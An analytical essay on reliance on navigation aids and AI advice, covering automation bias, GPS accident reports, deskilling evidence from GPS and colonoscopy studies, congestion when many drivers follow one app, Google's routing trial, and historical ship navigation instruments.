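Explanations of AI advice often have the effect that Dzindolet and colleagues found. In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), reading an explanation of an AI's prediction raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Their confidence was 3.66 before they saw the prediction, 3.61 after they saw it, and 3.81 after they read the explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a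 language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Explaining the AI's uncertainty had no measurable effect on people's confidence in an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Participants' average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 whether or not they received such an explanation, though they were slightly more confident when the AI was more certain. Work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited in *AI, Take the Wheel*, is more promising. It found that explanations improved reliance when they showed where and why the AI might fail.

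### The age of traffic data and stated accuracy

A traffic jam report becomes less reliable as it ages, so knowing its age helps the driver judge that particular piece of advice. In a questionnaire by Schaub and colleagues, 30 people rated the report's age as the most important fact about a jam, at 4.8 out of 5.

Their desk experiment included a jam in which staying on the original route was quicker than taking a detour. One group saw only the detour's length and duration. The other could compare the original route with two detours, and could open a screen showing the age of the report, the cause of the jam and whether it was growing. In the second group, 61.9% chose the quicker route, compared with 38.1% in the first.

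That is 13 people out of 21 compared with eight, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also did not test the effect of the report's age separately. The first group had no figures for the road they were on, so being able to compare routes may explain the whole improvement. Ten of the 12 people who opened the extra screen chose well, but people who open such screens may be more careful to begin with.

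Publishing an overall accuracy figure is easier still, but the evidence for its effect is mixed. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, ambulance drivers performed about equally well whether an aid was described as 75% or 95% reliable. According to Nizri and colleagues' summary, Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust more than the model's confidence in each prediction did. Even if people believe the overall figure, it averages across vehicles and roads, so a lorry driver would learn more from the app's accuracy for lorries on minor roads.

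### Practice with failures

Training could show people failures that they would otherwise wait years to see. A simulator can present ten serious mistakes in an afternoon, while someone who takes two trips a day with a phone that fails once in 1,000 trips would need almost 14 years to see ten. The evidence that such training would work is indirect. Li and Steyvers' participants learned quickly from frequent errors with immediate feedback, and Parasuraman and colleagues' participants caught more failures when the automated routine's performance varied.

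Trainees who are shown failures may conclude that failures are common. Dzindolet and colleagues' students lost trust in reliable aids after seeing them err, and a driver who has watched ten serious navigation failures in an afternoon might stop using a phone that navigates reliably. Trainers would need to tell her how rare such failures are and choose examples that show her where they occur.

Training could also correct people's opinion of their own ability. In the experiment on explanations, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds that a person would adopt a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. That is sensible if confident people are usually right, but *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people in which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. Training might help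 these people more by showing them their own wrong turns than by showing them the phone's.

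## Following wrong directions and losing the skill to notice

Most wrong directions do no lasting harm, because drivers correct them as they go. Brown and Laurier (2012) documented this in *The Normal Natural Troubles of Driving with GPS* by filming people using navigation devices on everyday journeys. They found five sources of trouble: the destination, the route, the map and sensors, the timing of instructions, and the device's inflexibility when a driver wanted to do something else.

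A driver told to "turn left in 200 metres" has to judge when she has gone 200 metres and whether the entrance to a car park counts as a left turn. Brown and Laurier therefore describe following directions as skilled work rather than simple obedience, because people compare each instruction with the road and fill in what it leaves out. TravTek's designers had planned for drivers to make one such correction when they put the "hop left" and "hop right" buttons on the steering wheel.

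A driver can correct a navigation system's error only if she notices it in time. She can see that the car's symbol is on the wrong street, but she can't see a low bridge around the next bend.

### News reports of 158 incidents

Journalists use the phrase "death by GPS" for cases in which repair fails badly. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) made the first systematic study of these cases in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*. They asked police departments and national agencies for data and found that nobody kept a database, so they borrowed a method from public health, where researchers have used newspapers to study rare events such as homicide-suicides.

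Researchers searched a news archive for stories published in English since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and duplicate reports, they had 158 stories, each about a different incident. Two researchers trained in geography and computer science then classified what had happened, how serious it was and how navigation technology had contributed. They left a category blank when a story gave too little information.

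| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Crash involving one vehicle | 51 |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 |
| Vehicle stranded or stuck | 31 |
| Long detour | 25 |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 |
| Trespass | 5 |

In all, 52 people died. In one of the least serious cases, a group of skiers bound for the Alpine resort of La Plagne arrived at Plagne, 715 kilometres away.

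The researchers could identify a technological cause in about 120 incidents. In 64 of these, the map showed the road in the right place, but details about it were missing or wrong. Thirty of the 64 involved the road's physical condition, such as its width or surface, and 17 involved the height of a bridge or other obstacle. Unclear instructions contributed to 18 incidents and unsuitable route preferences to another 18. In one of the route preference incidents, a Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option and became stranded on a little-maintained road in Nevada for 49 days, during which the husband died.

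Drivers in Brown and Laurier's study were annoyed when the navigation system showed their car in the wrong place, but such errors caused none of the incidents that Lin and colleagues collected. This is probably because drivers notice these errors early enough to respond. A bad route can be harder to notice in time, since a dirt road may look passable for an hour before the car gets stuck.

Not all of these people were following wrong advice. Distraction, which can cause a crash even when the directions are correct, played a part in 21 of the deadly incidents. In five of those, the driver was using a feature that wasn't needed for navigation. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

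### Why the reports can't yield an accident rate

News stories can't be used to calculate an accident rate (incidents per trip made with guidance) because they don't give the total number of incidents or trips. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what share of all incidents they found, and that journalists may be more likely to report fatal ones.

That second problem could greatly distort the results. In the researchers' table, 44 of the 158 incidents, or 28%, involved deaths. If newspapers reported every fatal incident but only one in ten of the others, the 114 non-fatal reports would represent 1,140 incidents, and the true share of fatal ones would be about 4%.

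Selection also affects the comparison with ordinary accidents. Single-vehicle crashes made up 57% of those in the news reports but only 15% of those in a representative sample of crashes reported to American police. This may be because navigation devices lead people into walls and low bridges, but editors are also more likely to report a lorry wedged under a bridge than a collision at traffic lights, and reporters are more likely to ask the lorry driver about his satnav.

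Where the researchers could tell whether drivers were local, 78% were not. Visitors' risk per guided trip is about 3.5 times that of locals (78/22) if half of all guided trips take place away from home, but the same if 78% do. The counts are better evidence of how navigation can fail than of how often it fails.

Lin and colleagues want designers to prevent these failures by making devices consider the vehicle and the weather when choosing a route. They consider general warnings to be attentive ineffective. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), describes a team that favours giving drivers more responsibility. In Herisau, for example, cars and delivery trucks keep getting stuck on a steep gravel track that is closed to vehicles, because their drivers follow the device instead of looking at the signs. More attention would help there, though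 it would help much less on a road where somebody had removed the signs.

### The bridge in Hickory

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson, a 47-year-old medical device salesman, stayed to help clean up after his daughter's ninth birthday party near Hickory, North Carolina. His wife had already taken the children home. State troopers believe he left and crashed shortly after 11 p.m. (WSOC-TV, 2022). His Jeep overturned in Snow Creek, where a flood had washed out the road years earlier, and he drowned. A friend of his wife found the Jeep the next morning.

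Troopers found that the road was private and that no barriers blocked it that night. The station had reported on the same gap in 2014, when it had barriers. Troopers had heard that vandals later damaged the barriers and that someone removed them, but KTVU's *North Carolina man dead after following GPS to destroyed bridge* cites a report that they washed away.

The evidence about the phone is weaker. Soon after the crash, the family's lawyer said only that he believed Paxson had been using GPS, and divers were still looking for the phone. A year later, Paxson's wife said he had put directions home into Google Maps shortly before leaving, according to WCNC's *'Little regard for human life'* (2023). In screenshots the station compared, MapQuest showed a break in the road at the creek and Google Maps did not. The screenshots support the claim that Google's map was wrong but don't establish which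 directions Paxson received.

The family sued Google for negligence in September 2023, claiming that the company knew about the collapse but failed to update its map, as Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Their lawyers produced a user's report from September 2020 asking Google to correct the map, and said that the same person complained again two months later. The family also sued the people it holds responsible for the road. The law firm Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky gives the plaintiff's account in *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023). In a public response quoted by WSOC-TV (2023), Google expressed sympathy and said that it was reviewing the lawsuit. It neither accepted nor disputed the claims, which a court would have to test.

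Paxson had no barrier to warn him of the gap, and his family had not known about it. It was dark and raining. A driver at 30 miles an hour on a wet road needs roughly 40 metres to stop, so he would have to recognise a hole in dark tarmac from about that distance. If Paxson's phone showed a continuous road, it gave him no reason to slow down and look for a hole.

The case is poor evidence of automation bias, because someone driving the same road from a paper map might also have gone into the creek. If the lawyers' account is right, Google had better information than the driver did. Two user reports described the hazard, and the suit argues that traffic data should have shown Google that nobody was driving across. But a company can't safely accept every report without checking it, because maps can also show open roads as closed, as happened in Scotland in 2026.

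### The light-rail tracks in Seattle

At about 6.20 p.m. on 2 June 2026, a woman drove along Seattle's light-rail tracks and stopped on the elevated section at Mount Baker Station. NDTV reported that she had gone a quarter of a mile. Crews cut the power and removed the car, and trains on the line stopped for two hours.

Police sergeant Patrick Michaud said the driver was 70 and did not appear impaired, but was very confused and took a long time to answer questions. Officials did not yet know how she got onto the tracks. The *Seattle Times* suggested she might have entered where the rails are level with the road, about half a mile south of the station. That is twice the distance she reportedly drove, so either one of the figures is wrong or she entered somewhere else. NDTV says she was following GPS directions but doesn't attribute this to the police.

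If she did turn at the suggested spot, an ambiguous instruction might explain the first mistake. Lin and colleagues describe a man driving at night who was told to turn right where a motorway slip road ran beside a railway. He turned onto the railway, drove ten kilometres, and jumped out before a train destroyed the car. The instruction was correct, but it didn't distinguish the road from the track.

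It is harder to explain why the Seattle driver continued. It was daylight, and the rails beneath her and the tracks' rise above the street contradicted any belief that she was on a road. But she could have realised her mistake without knowing how to get off the tracks, and turning round may have looked more dangerous than going on. Her confusion might also have caused the mistake without the phone playing any part. The Utah plates suggest that she was a visitor, but that alone doesn't show that she depended on directions.

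### Errors of omission and commission

Accident reports can't show what the same driver would have done without a phone. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same task with and without a computer aid. Students did a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, monitored gauges and responded to events. Some had only the gauges. Others also had an aid that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but could be wrong.

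The aid sometimes gave no alert when the gauges showed that something needed attention. Missing such an event is an error of omission. People without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, compared with 59% for people with it. At other times, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted. Following it is an error of commission, which people with the aid made about 65% of the time.

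The omission result is the better evidence that an aid can replace a person's own monitoring, because both groups had the same gauges and the same events to detect. The commission figure can't be compared directly between the groups, because the other group never received a wrong recommendation. It does show that people can follow bad advice even when they have correct information and know how to use that information.

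The experiment doesn't show that aids usually make people worse off. People caught 97% of these events alone, so there was little left for an aid to improve. Suppose that people respond correctly to every event that an aid announces, to 59% of those it misses, and to a share h of all events when they have no aid. If the aid misses a share m, it improves performance when

1 − 0.41m > h

If people alone would catch 97% of events, the aid has to miss fewer than about 7% to help them. If they would catch only 80%, an aid that missed up to 48% would still help. These limits are too high because they assume people respond to every alert, which few do, but they show why an aid can be useful even when it strongly biases the people using it.

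The driving cases only partly match the experiment. The Seattle driver most resembles a student who followed a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, if she did receive a misleading direction. If Google's map omitted the gap in Hickory, it failed in the way that leads to errors of omission, but Paxson had no gauge to consult. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 1995 while they relied on a faulty GPS position, had other ways to find out where they were.

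### GPS use and spatial memory

Even an alert driver needs some knowledge to recognise a bad direction. If she knows the hospital is north of the river, a turn south should make her suspicious. Long use of guidance might weaken this ability, and Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for such an effect in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*.

Researchers asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS over their lives, then tested them in virtual environments. The tests measured how well people remembered landmarks, formed a mental map and found their way without guidance. People with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory.

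That result could reflect selection, since people who get lost easily have more reason to buy a navigation device. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this, noting that the heavier users did not report using GPS because of a poor sense of direction. This is some evidence, but people may not know how good their sense of direction is, or why they took up a habit years ago.

They also retested 13 of the participants three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. This is more persuasive than a single comparison between people because it tracks changes within each person. But with only 13 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also did not decide who used GPS, so someone whose memory was already getting worse might have used it more as a result.

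*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola and colleagues, 2024) pooled earlier studies and found the same association in a larger sample. People who used GPS more tended to know their surroundings less well and to have a poorer sense of direction. Pooling makes the association more certain but doesn't show what causes it.

The evidence for a short-term effect is stronger. Lin and colleagues cite a laboratory simulation by Gardony and colleagues in which navigation aids seemed to impair people's ability to take in their surroundings and stay oriented. They also cite interviews and observations by Leshed and colleagues, who found that drivers using GPS were less engaged with the places they passed through. But people can fail to learn a particular route without becoming worse at learning routes in general. A driver who has used her phone every day since moving to a town may not know her way around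 because she never learned it. If she could learn it in a week without the phone, her general ability is intact.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use guidance or go without it for many months, then test everyone on unfamiliar roads. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, a lasting loss of spatial memory is plausible but unproven.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

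The clearest evidence of a fall in unaided performance comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, benign growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021.

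After the software was introduced, doctors performed some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma.

| | Patients examined | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
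| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Selection is less of a problem here than in the GPS study, because weaker doctors did not simply choose the software while stronger ones went without it.

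Other things could have changed between the two periods, though. The centres performed 74% more examinations in the second period (1,382, up from 795), and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have been healthier. These explanations are harder to dismiss because, as the last row of the table shows, even doctors with the software found adenomas less often than unaided doctors had before. Since randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection, either the doctors' own detection fell so far that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else reduced the rate for everyone.

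Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have changed a habit, for instance by waiting for the software to mark an area rather than searching for themselves. The effect on patients would be the same, but a habit might be quicker to reverse. Researchers could distinguish the two by following doctors after they stop using the software.

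### When losing a skill is a fair trade

Some people reply that a skill is worth keeping only if one is likely to need it. The familiar commute is one way to test this. A driver loses 0.5 minutes on average if she follows the phone, and 0.3 minutes plus the effort if she decides for herself. If she counts the effort as another 0.3 minutes (18 seconds), following the phone saves her the equivalent of six seconds a trip.

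Now suppose that after a year of following she would be right only 90% of the time on her own, down from 97%. (This figure is invented.) On a day when the phone is dead, her mistakes cost a minute on average instead of 0.3, so she is 42 seconds worse off. If she needs to drive without it on a share f of her trips, the trade is worthwhile when

6 × (1 − f) > 42 × f

which means that f has to be below one in eight. Most people's phones work far more often than that. She does well to let the skill go, even though it was slightly better than the phone.

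The calculation changes if the skill also protects her from dangerous advice. Knowing the local roads might help a great deal when a bridge is missing, as it did for Paxson's neighbours, though an unaided sense of direction would help little. A driver can also lose the ability to plan a route but still notice when something is badly wrong. Lin and colleagues mention a driver in Belgium who set out for a nearby railway station and ended up in Croatia. Noticing that mistake required only a rough idea of how long the trip should take, not a mental map of the city.

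The person who saves effort by relying on an aid may also not be the one harmed when the skill fades. A driver who forgets the way is late herself, but if a doctor misses an adenoma on a day when the software isn't available, the patient may develop cancer. Relying on the software is fair to patients only if detection with it is good enough to make up for worse detection without it. In the Polish figures, the detection rate with the software was lower than the earlier rate without it, so they don't support the claim that patients gained. They don't refute it either, because of the changes in workload.

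### How lost skill justifies more reliance

A fall in skill also changes whether the driver should follow the phone. Before she began following it on her commute, doing so made sense only if avoiding the effort of deciding was worth more than 12 seconds to her. After a year, it makes sense even if deciding takes no effort, although the phone has not improved.

Suppose that the same year halves her chance of catching an error when she checks the advice, from 80% to 40%.

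| Familiar commute | Before | After a year of following |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's own choice is right | 97% | 90% |
| Average loss from her own choices | 18 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average loss from following the phone | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Longest check worth making | 24 seconds | 12 seconds |

A 15-second check that was worthwhile at first is now a waste of time, so the user stops making it and gets less practice at noticing errors. Each step is reasonable given her remaining skill.

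A small difference at the start can therefore matter for years. Two drivers might know the road equally well and have the same phone, but one values the effort of deciding at 10 seconds and the other at 15. The first keeps choosing her own roads and stays at 97%, while the second follows the phone and drops to 90%. After a year, neither has any reason to change. Someone who observed only the second driver would be right to conclude that she should now follow the phone, but wrong to infer that the phone had always been better than she was.

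The same problem can make an aid look more useful than it is. In the Polish examinations done after AI was introduced, the software seems to add 2.9 percentage points to the detection rate. If using it had lowered the doctors' unaided performance, part of that gain would only make up for the loss. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring how people perform before they get the aid, as Budzyń and colleagues did.

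Practice can interrupt the process. If the driver still has her original skill and chooses her own road on one commute in five, she loses six seconds each time, or about a second per trip on average. That is a small loss if it keeps her at 97%. Neither the GPS study nor the colonoscopy study was designed to measure how much practice people need to keep such a skill.

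## When many drivers follow the same advice

The calculations so far assume that one driver's choice is too small to affect traffic. But if thousands of drivers take the same recommended road, they slow it down, which may make the phone's advice wrong even if it was right when given.

### Two roads and 100 drivers

Suppose 100 drivers travel from the same suburb to the same town every morning. The coast road always takes 60 minutes. The time on the valley road is 0.6 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers using it, so the trip takes six minutes with ten drivers and an hour with all 100.

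If every driver has an app that recommends the faster road, they all end up on the valley road. Even when 99 drivers are already there, the last one loses nothing by joining them. Every trip then takes 60 minutes, as it would if the valley road did not exist.

If n drivers take the valley road, the average time for all 100 is

[0.6n × n + 60 × (100 − n)] / 100

| Drivers on the valley road | Time on the valley road | Average for all 100 drivers |
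|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 minutes | 50.4 minutes |
| 50 | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 80 | 48 minutes | 50.4 minutes |
| 100 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

The average travel time is lowest when drivers split evenly. A driver who joins 50 others in the valley saves herself 29.4 minutes but delays each of them by 0.6 minutes, or 30 minutes in total. The app would correctly show the valley as faster for her, but the group would be slightly worse off if she took it.

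To keep the even split, the app would have to send 50 people along the slower road. Drivers could take turns, so that everyone averaged 45 minutes, but anyone who refused her turn would save almost half an hour that morning. The best route for one driver therefore differs from the best pattern for all of them, and an app can't always recommend both.

The top half of the table also explains why early users did well. According to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), most early research found large benefits for informed drivers when there were few of them, and traffic as a whole probably flowed better too.

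A change in the advice can also move everyone at once. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents repeatedly chose between two roads. When the researchers replaced a message containing a warning with reports that gave only numbers, 96% to 100% of the agents moved to the road that had been almost empty. Trips in that round averaged 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips in later rounds averaged 67 to 74 minutes. This is weak evidence about human drivers because, as the title indicates, people respond differently to the same warning.

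### How the benefit changes with adoption

*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, a study by Arora, Cabannes and colleagues at Google, simulated a day's traffic in Salt Lake City to estimate how much time the app saves its users. The researchers first sent vehicles along routes that people had actually driven. They then randomly selected as many vehicles as had requested directions from Google Maps and gave them the fastest route. These vehicles saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time, or 39 seconds on a ten-minute trip. Those whose route changed saved an average of 12.5%.

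The day was in December 2020, when the pandemic had reduced traffic, and the researchers expect larger savings as congestion returns. That is plausible for the users, but drivers also delay each other most in congestion. The savings cover only the rerouted vehicles, so the simulation can't show whether the city benefited overall. All other vehicles kept their original routes, and the researchers did not report whether those trips became quicker or slower.

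Results from an independent simulation were more mixed. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) modelled the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of drivers who followed an app from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. At full adoption, drivers used up to 14% fewer stretches of road than when nobody followed an app. In heavy traffic in Rome, Google Maps reduced carbon dioxide emissions most when 40% of drivers followed it. When all of them did, emissions were 2.2% higher than with no guidance. In Milan, though, emissions kept falling as more drivers followed Google Maps.

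The simulation may exaggerate the crowding. The researchers requested routes based on typical traffic rather than live conditions, so the apps could not redirect anyone as the recommended roads filled up.

*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) reports another simulation, in which traffic improved when 30% to 60% of drivers followed live routing. The numbers in the two-road example happen to give a similar result, and they also make the gain from coordination look larger than it may be in a real city. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a model of Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics. Drivers who kept to their usual routes took up to 7% longer than when each driver was given the quickest route, or when all were given the routes that worked best for drivers overall. Most of the benefit there came from good information, and it is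 unclear how much coordination added.

### Google's trial in ten cities

Google has since tested a mild form of coordination on real traffic. *Nature Cities* published the results in June 2026, and *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the trial for Google Research. In each of ten large US cities, the researchers selected about 100 stretches of road that were often congested. For six months, they alternated normal routing days with days when the program treated those stretches as slower than they were.

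Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes and another route takes 20.5. Adding a one-minute penalty to the motorway puts the other route at the top of the list. The researchers chose alternatives with similar travel times and similar kinds of road, and fewer than 2% of trips received a different recommendation.

They changed the routing for a whole city at a time because rerouting only some drivers on a given day would have left the motorway emptier for the other drivers too. Comparing the two groups would then have hidden much of the benefit.

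Speeds on the selected stretches rose by a median of about 2%. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, they rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times. The wider result matters more because it includes the roads that took the diverted cars, so Google had not simply moved the jams. The largest improvement on the selected stretches was 4.6%, in Los Angeles, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026).

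The same article reports that rerouted drivers lost about 30 seconds on average. RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), an opinion piece against the trial, gives the same figure and an average time saving of 0.25% per trip. If that average covers every trip, 100 half-hour trips save seven and a half minutes in total, even though two rerouted drivers lose 30 seconds each.

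Such a small diversion can help because traffic on a nearly full road speeds up noticeably when a few cars leave. Michael Manville, a planning researcher who was not involved, told reporters that the trial confirmed this long-held view. Alexandre Bayen, who co-wrote the paper, said that the team deliberately kept the changes marginal because more people would drive if the roads became much faster.

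Outsiders can't fully check these figures because Google keeps the trip data confidential, although RedState notes that the journal's reviewers examined the paper and that Google released its statistical code. iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* points out that the environmental benefit, which Google puts at thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide per city per year, is a projection.

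### Consent and the purpose of a route

RedState says that Google told none of the drivers about the trial. But iPhoned's *Google Maps laat bewust níét de snelste route zien* reports that it remained unclear whether drivers knew, and that Google would not tell the news site SFGATE whether local authorities knew.

The argument for the trial is that it delayed a few people by half a minute and helped everyone on the road, including those without the app. The researchers also stress that drivers could still refuse the route or use another app. But a driver who assumes that the first route on the screen is the fastest doesn't know there is anything to refuse, so she can't decide whether to give up 30 seconds for other people. In Lee and See's terms, she is wrong about the purpose of the advice, even if she knows its performance well.

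The same drivers may also be delayed repeatedly. A commuter whose usual road crossed a selected stretch could have been rerouted twice a day on every treatment day. Over 60 such days, her detours would add up to an hour of extra travel time, minus any time she saved because other drivers were rerouted.

Google could have announced the trial in advance and let people opt out without revealing which days were treatment days, since that knowledge might have changed how drivers behaved and spoiled the measurement. The company already promotes fuel-efficient routes, which may be slower. In *New Maps updates to help you get around Europe more sustainably*, it reports that 500 million trips a month use fuel-efficient routing, though this figure doesn't show how many of those drivers deliberately chose it.

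Companies may also have less public-spirited aims. Planetizen (2019) summarises an argument by the journalist Laura Bliss that Waze, as a profit-seeking business, will put the value of its data ahead of better traffic. The trial by Google, which owns Waze, is weak evidence against her argument, since the researchers were trying to improve traffic. But a company could use the same kind of penalty equally well for other purposes, such as sending drivers past a restaurant that pays for the extra customers.

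Drivers would be unlikely to detect this from experience. RedState reports that an ordinary commute varies from day to day by 40 times the trial's average saving, and that, according to the paper, users are unlikely to notice the changes. An arrival time can be accurate to the minute even when the company chose the route for someone else's benefit. Drivers need disclosure or an outside audit to learn who benefits.

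A California bill, AB 2015, would require the state transport agency to work with local governments to study how navigation apps affect roads, and to report by the start of 2028. On 11 September 2026, unwire.hk reported that the legislature had passed the bill and that it was awaiting the governor's decision.

### Shortcuts through residential streets

People who never open an app can still be harmed by its advice. In a Fremont, California, test reported in ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*, Google Maps offered a route that left the motorway for city streets and cut a 32-minute drive to 28 minutes. The advice may well have been right for the driver, but an app that minimises her travel time doesn't account for the delays, noise and danger to residents.

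Fremont put up "no turn" signs, extra stop signs, and electronic signs telling drivers not to trust their apps. These measures made the shortcuts slower, and the apps stopped recommending them. But according to KSL's *Car navigation tech brings new twists and turns to driving*, the apps began recommending others, some along even smaller streets. The city also lengthened red lights for drivers who left the motorway. In effect, its engineers had begun to influence the apps' routes by changing the travel times the apps measure, which works only as long as no other street is quicker.

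### The A9 closure

In September 2026, Google Maps showed part of the A9, a main road through the Scottish Highlands, as closed when it was open. The app sent drivers onto a single-track road between Dunkeld and Pitlochry. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of major traffic problems.

*Navigacija jih je zavedla*, a Slovenian report based on one by the BBC, says the trouble began on a Friday. Cars, motorhomes and lorries met head-on where there was hardly room to pass, and drivers had to reverse or pull into fields. One resident needed 45 minutes for a drive of under five kilometres that normally takes ten minutes. She said her parents had not felt safe leaving home, even for a walk, and villagers worried that an ambulance or fire engine would struggle to get through. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026)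 reports that three villages were stuck for the whole weekend.

Drivers had little to check the app against. Kurir's *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u* notes that there was no physical barrier and that the closure appeared only on the screen. A missing barrier is poor evidence that a road is open, because a crash could be blocking it several miles ahead. So it was reasonable to believe the app, at least until Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, confirmed that the A9 was open and warned drivers against the diversion. Google later blamed a technical problem and removed the false closure.

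In the earlier inequality, L_aid, the loss from following wrong advice, was fixed. But the loss grew with each driver who took the diversion, so the first driver may have lost only a few minutes.

An error rate doesn't capture this difference. Suppose that 1,000 people drive the A9 once a day, and that each of them, navigating alone, wrongly turns onto the single-track road once in 1,000 trips. About one car a day ends up there, and the residents barely notice. If all 1,000 drivers instead use an app that is wrong equally often, but for everyone at the same time, each driver's risk of a wrong turn stays the same, but the side road is quiet for 999 days and receives 1,000 cars on the next.

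An error can also be harder to discover when many drivers follow the advice. Phones moving at normal speed along a "closed" road are a sign that it is open, but each driver who followed the diversion left one fewer phone moving along the A9.

A correction to Google's map can also reach every user, but drivers have to wait until the company makes it. KALW (2017) reported that when Fremont put up a road sign to stop drivers using a shortcut, Waze accounted for it quickly, while Google Maps took more than three months to do so, despite repeated requests from city staff.

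## Rules for trusting instruments at sea and in the air

Ships' officers and airline pilots have less freedom to ignore their instruments than a driver has to ignore her phone's directions, because navies, shipping companies and aviation authorities set the rules. These rules cover which instruments officers and pilots carry, how they must check them and, in one case, when they must follow them.

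### Harrison's watch

The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows both the local time and the time at Greenwich can work out the ship's longitude. If the clock is wrong by four seconds, the calculated position is off by one minute of longitude, or one nautical mile at the equator. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies, which meant a clock had to be less than two minutes wrong on arrival.

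The clockmaker John Harrison built a large watch, now known as H4, that did much better. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761 and 1762, it was about five seconds out after 81 days, allowing for its known daily rate. The Board of Longitude, which judged the claims, suspected luck and asked for another trial. On the way to Barbados in 1764, the error was 39 seconds, or about ten miles. Harrison then had to explain the mechanism and show that other people could copy it before he could claim the full prize. He thought this unfair, but it was a sensible requirement for a navy, since most ships would carry copies.

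In a further test, however, Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, ran H4 at Greenwich for ten months and concluded that it could not be trusted to give longitude to within one degree on a six-week voyage. Harrison objected that Maskelyne favoured a rival method. James Cook took a copy of H4 on his second voyage, from 1772 to 1775, and came to rely on it. But the copy had cost about £500, and the Royal Navy did not routinely supply chronometers until about 1825.

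Maskelyne's preferred method used the moon, which moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour. The navigator measured the angle between the moon and a star, then looked up the Greenwich time at which that angle would occur. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the angle made the time wrong by about two minutes and the position wrong by about 30 miles. A good chronometer was far more precise, but its errors built up. If it gained five seconds a day more than the navigator allowed for, the position would be 75 miles out after 60 days. A lunar observation could expose that error because faults in the clock didn't affect it.

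### Why three clocks are better than two

Captains who could afford it also compared several chronometers with each other. HMS *Beagle* sailed in 1831 with 22.

Suppose that each clock has a 5% chance of going badly wrong on a voyage, independently of the others. A captain with one clock has a 5% chance of being misled without knowing it. With two, there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one fails. The clocks then disagree, so he knows that something is wrong but not which clock to believe. With three, the two good clocks agree and identify the bad one. The majority lets him down only if at least two fail:

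3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

A second chronometer is useful at sea because, if it disagrees with the first, the captain knows that his longitude is doubtful and can observe the moon or keep well away from the coast. The old advice to take one chronometer or three, but never two, therefore undervalues the second.

The 0.7% also depends on the clocks failing independently. A very cold cabin may slow all three, and if an officer sets them all to the same wrong time, comparing them won't reveal the error.

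### Radar in fog

On the night of 25 July 1956, the Italian liner *Andrea Doria* and the Swedish liner *Stockholm* collided off Nantucket, Massachusetts, and 51 people died. Officers on each ship had seen the other ship on radar well beforehand. The *Andrea Doria*'s officers expected to pass right side to right side and turned left to widen the gap. The *Stockholm*'s officer expected to pass left side to left side and turned right. Each turn made sense if the officers who made it had read their radar correctly.

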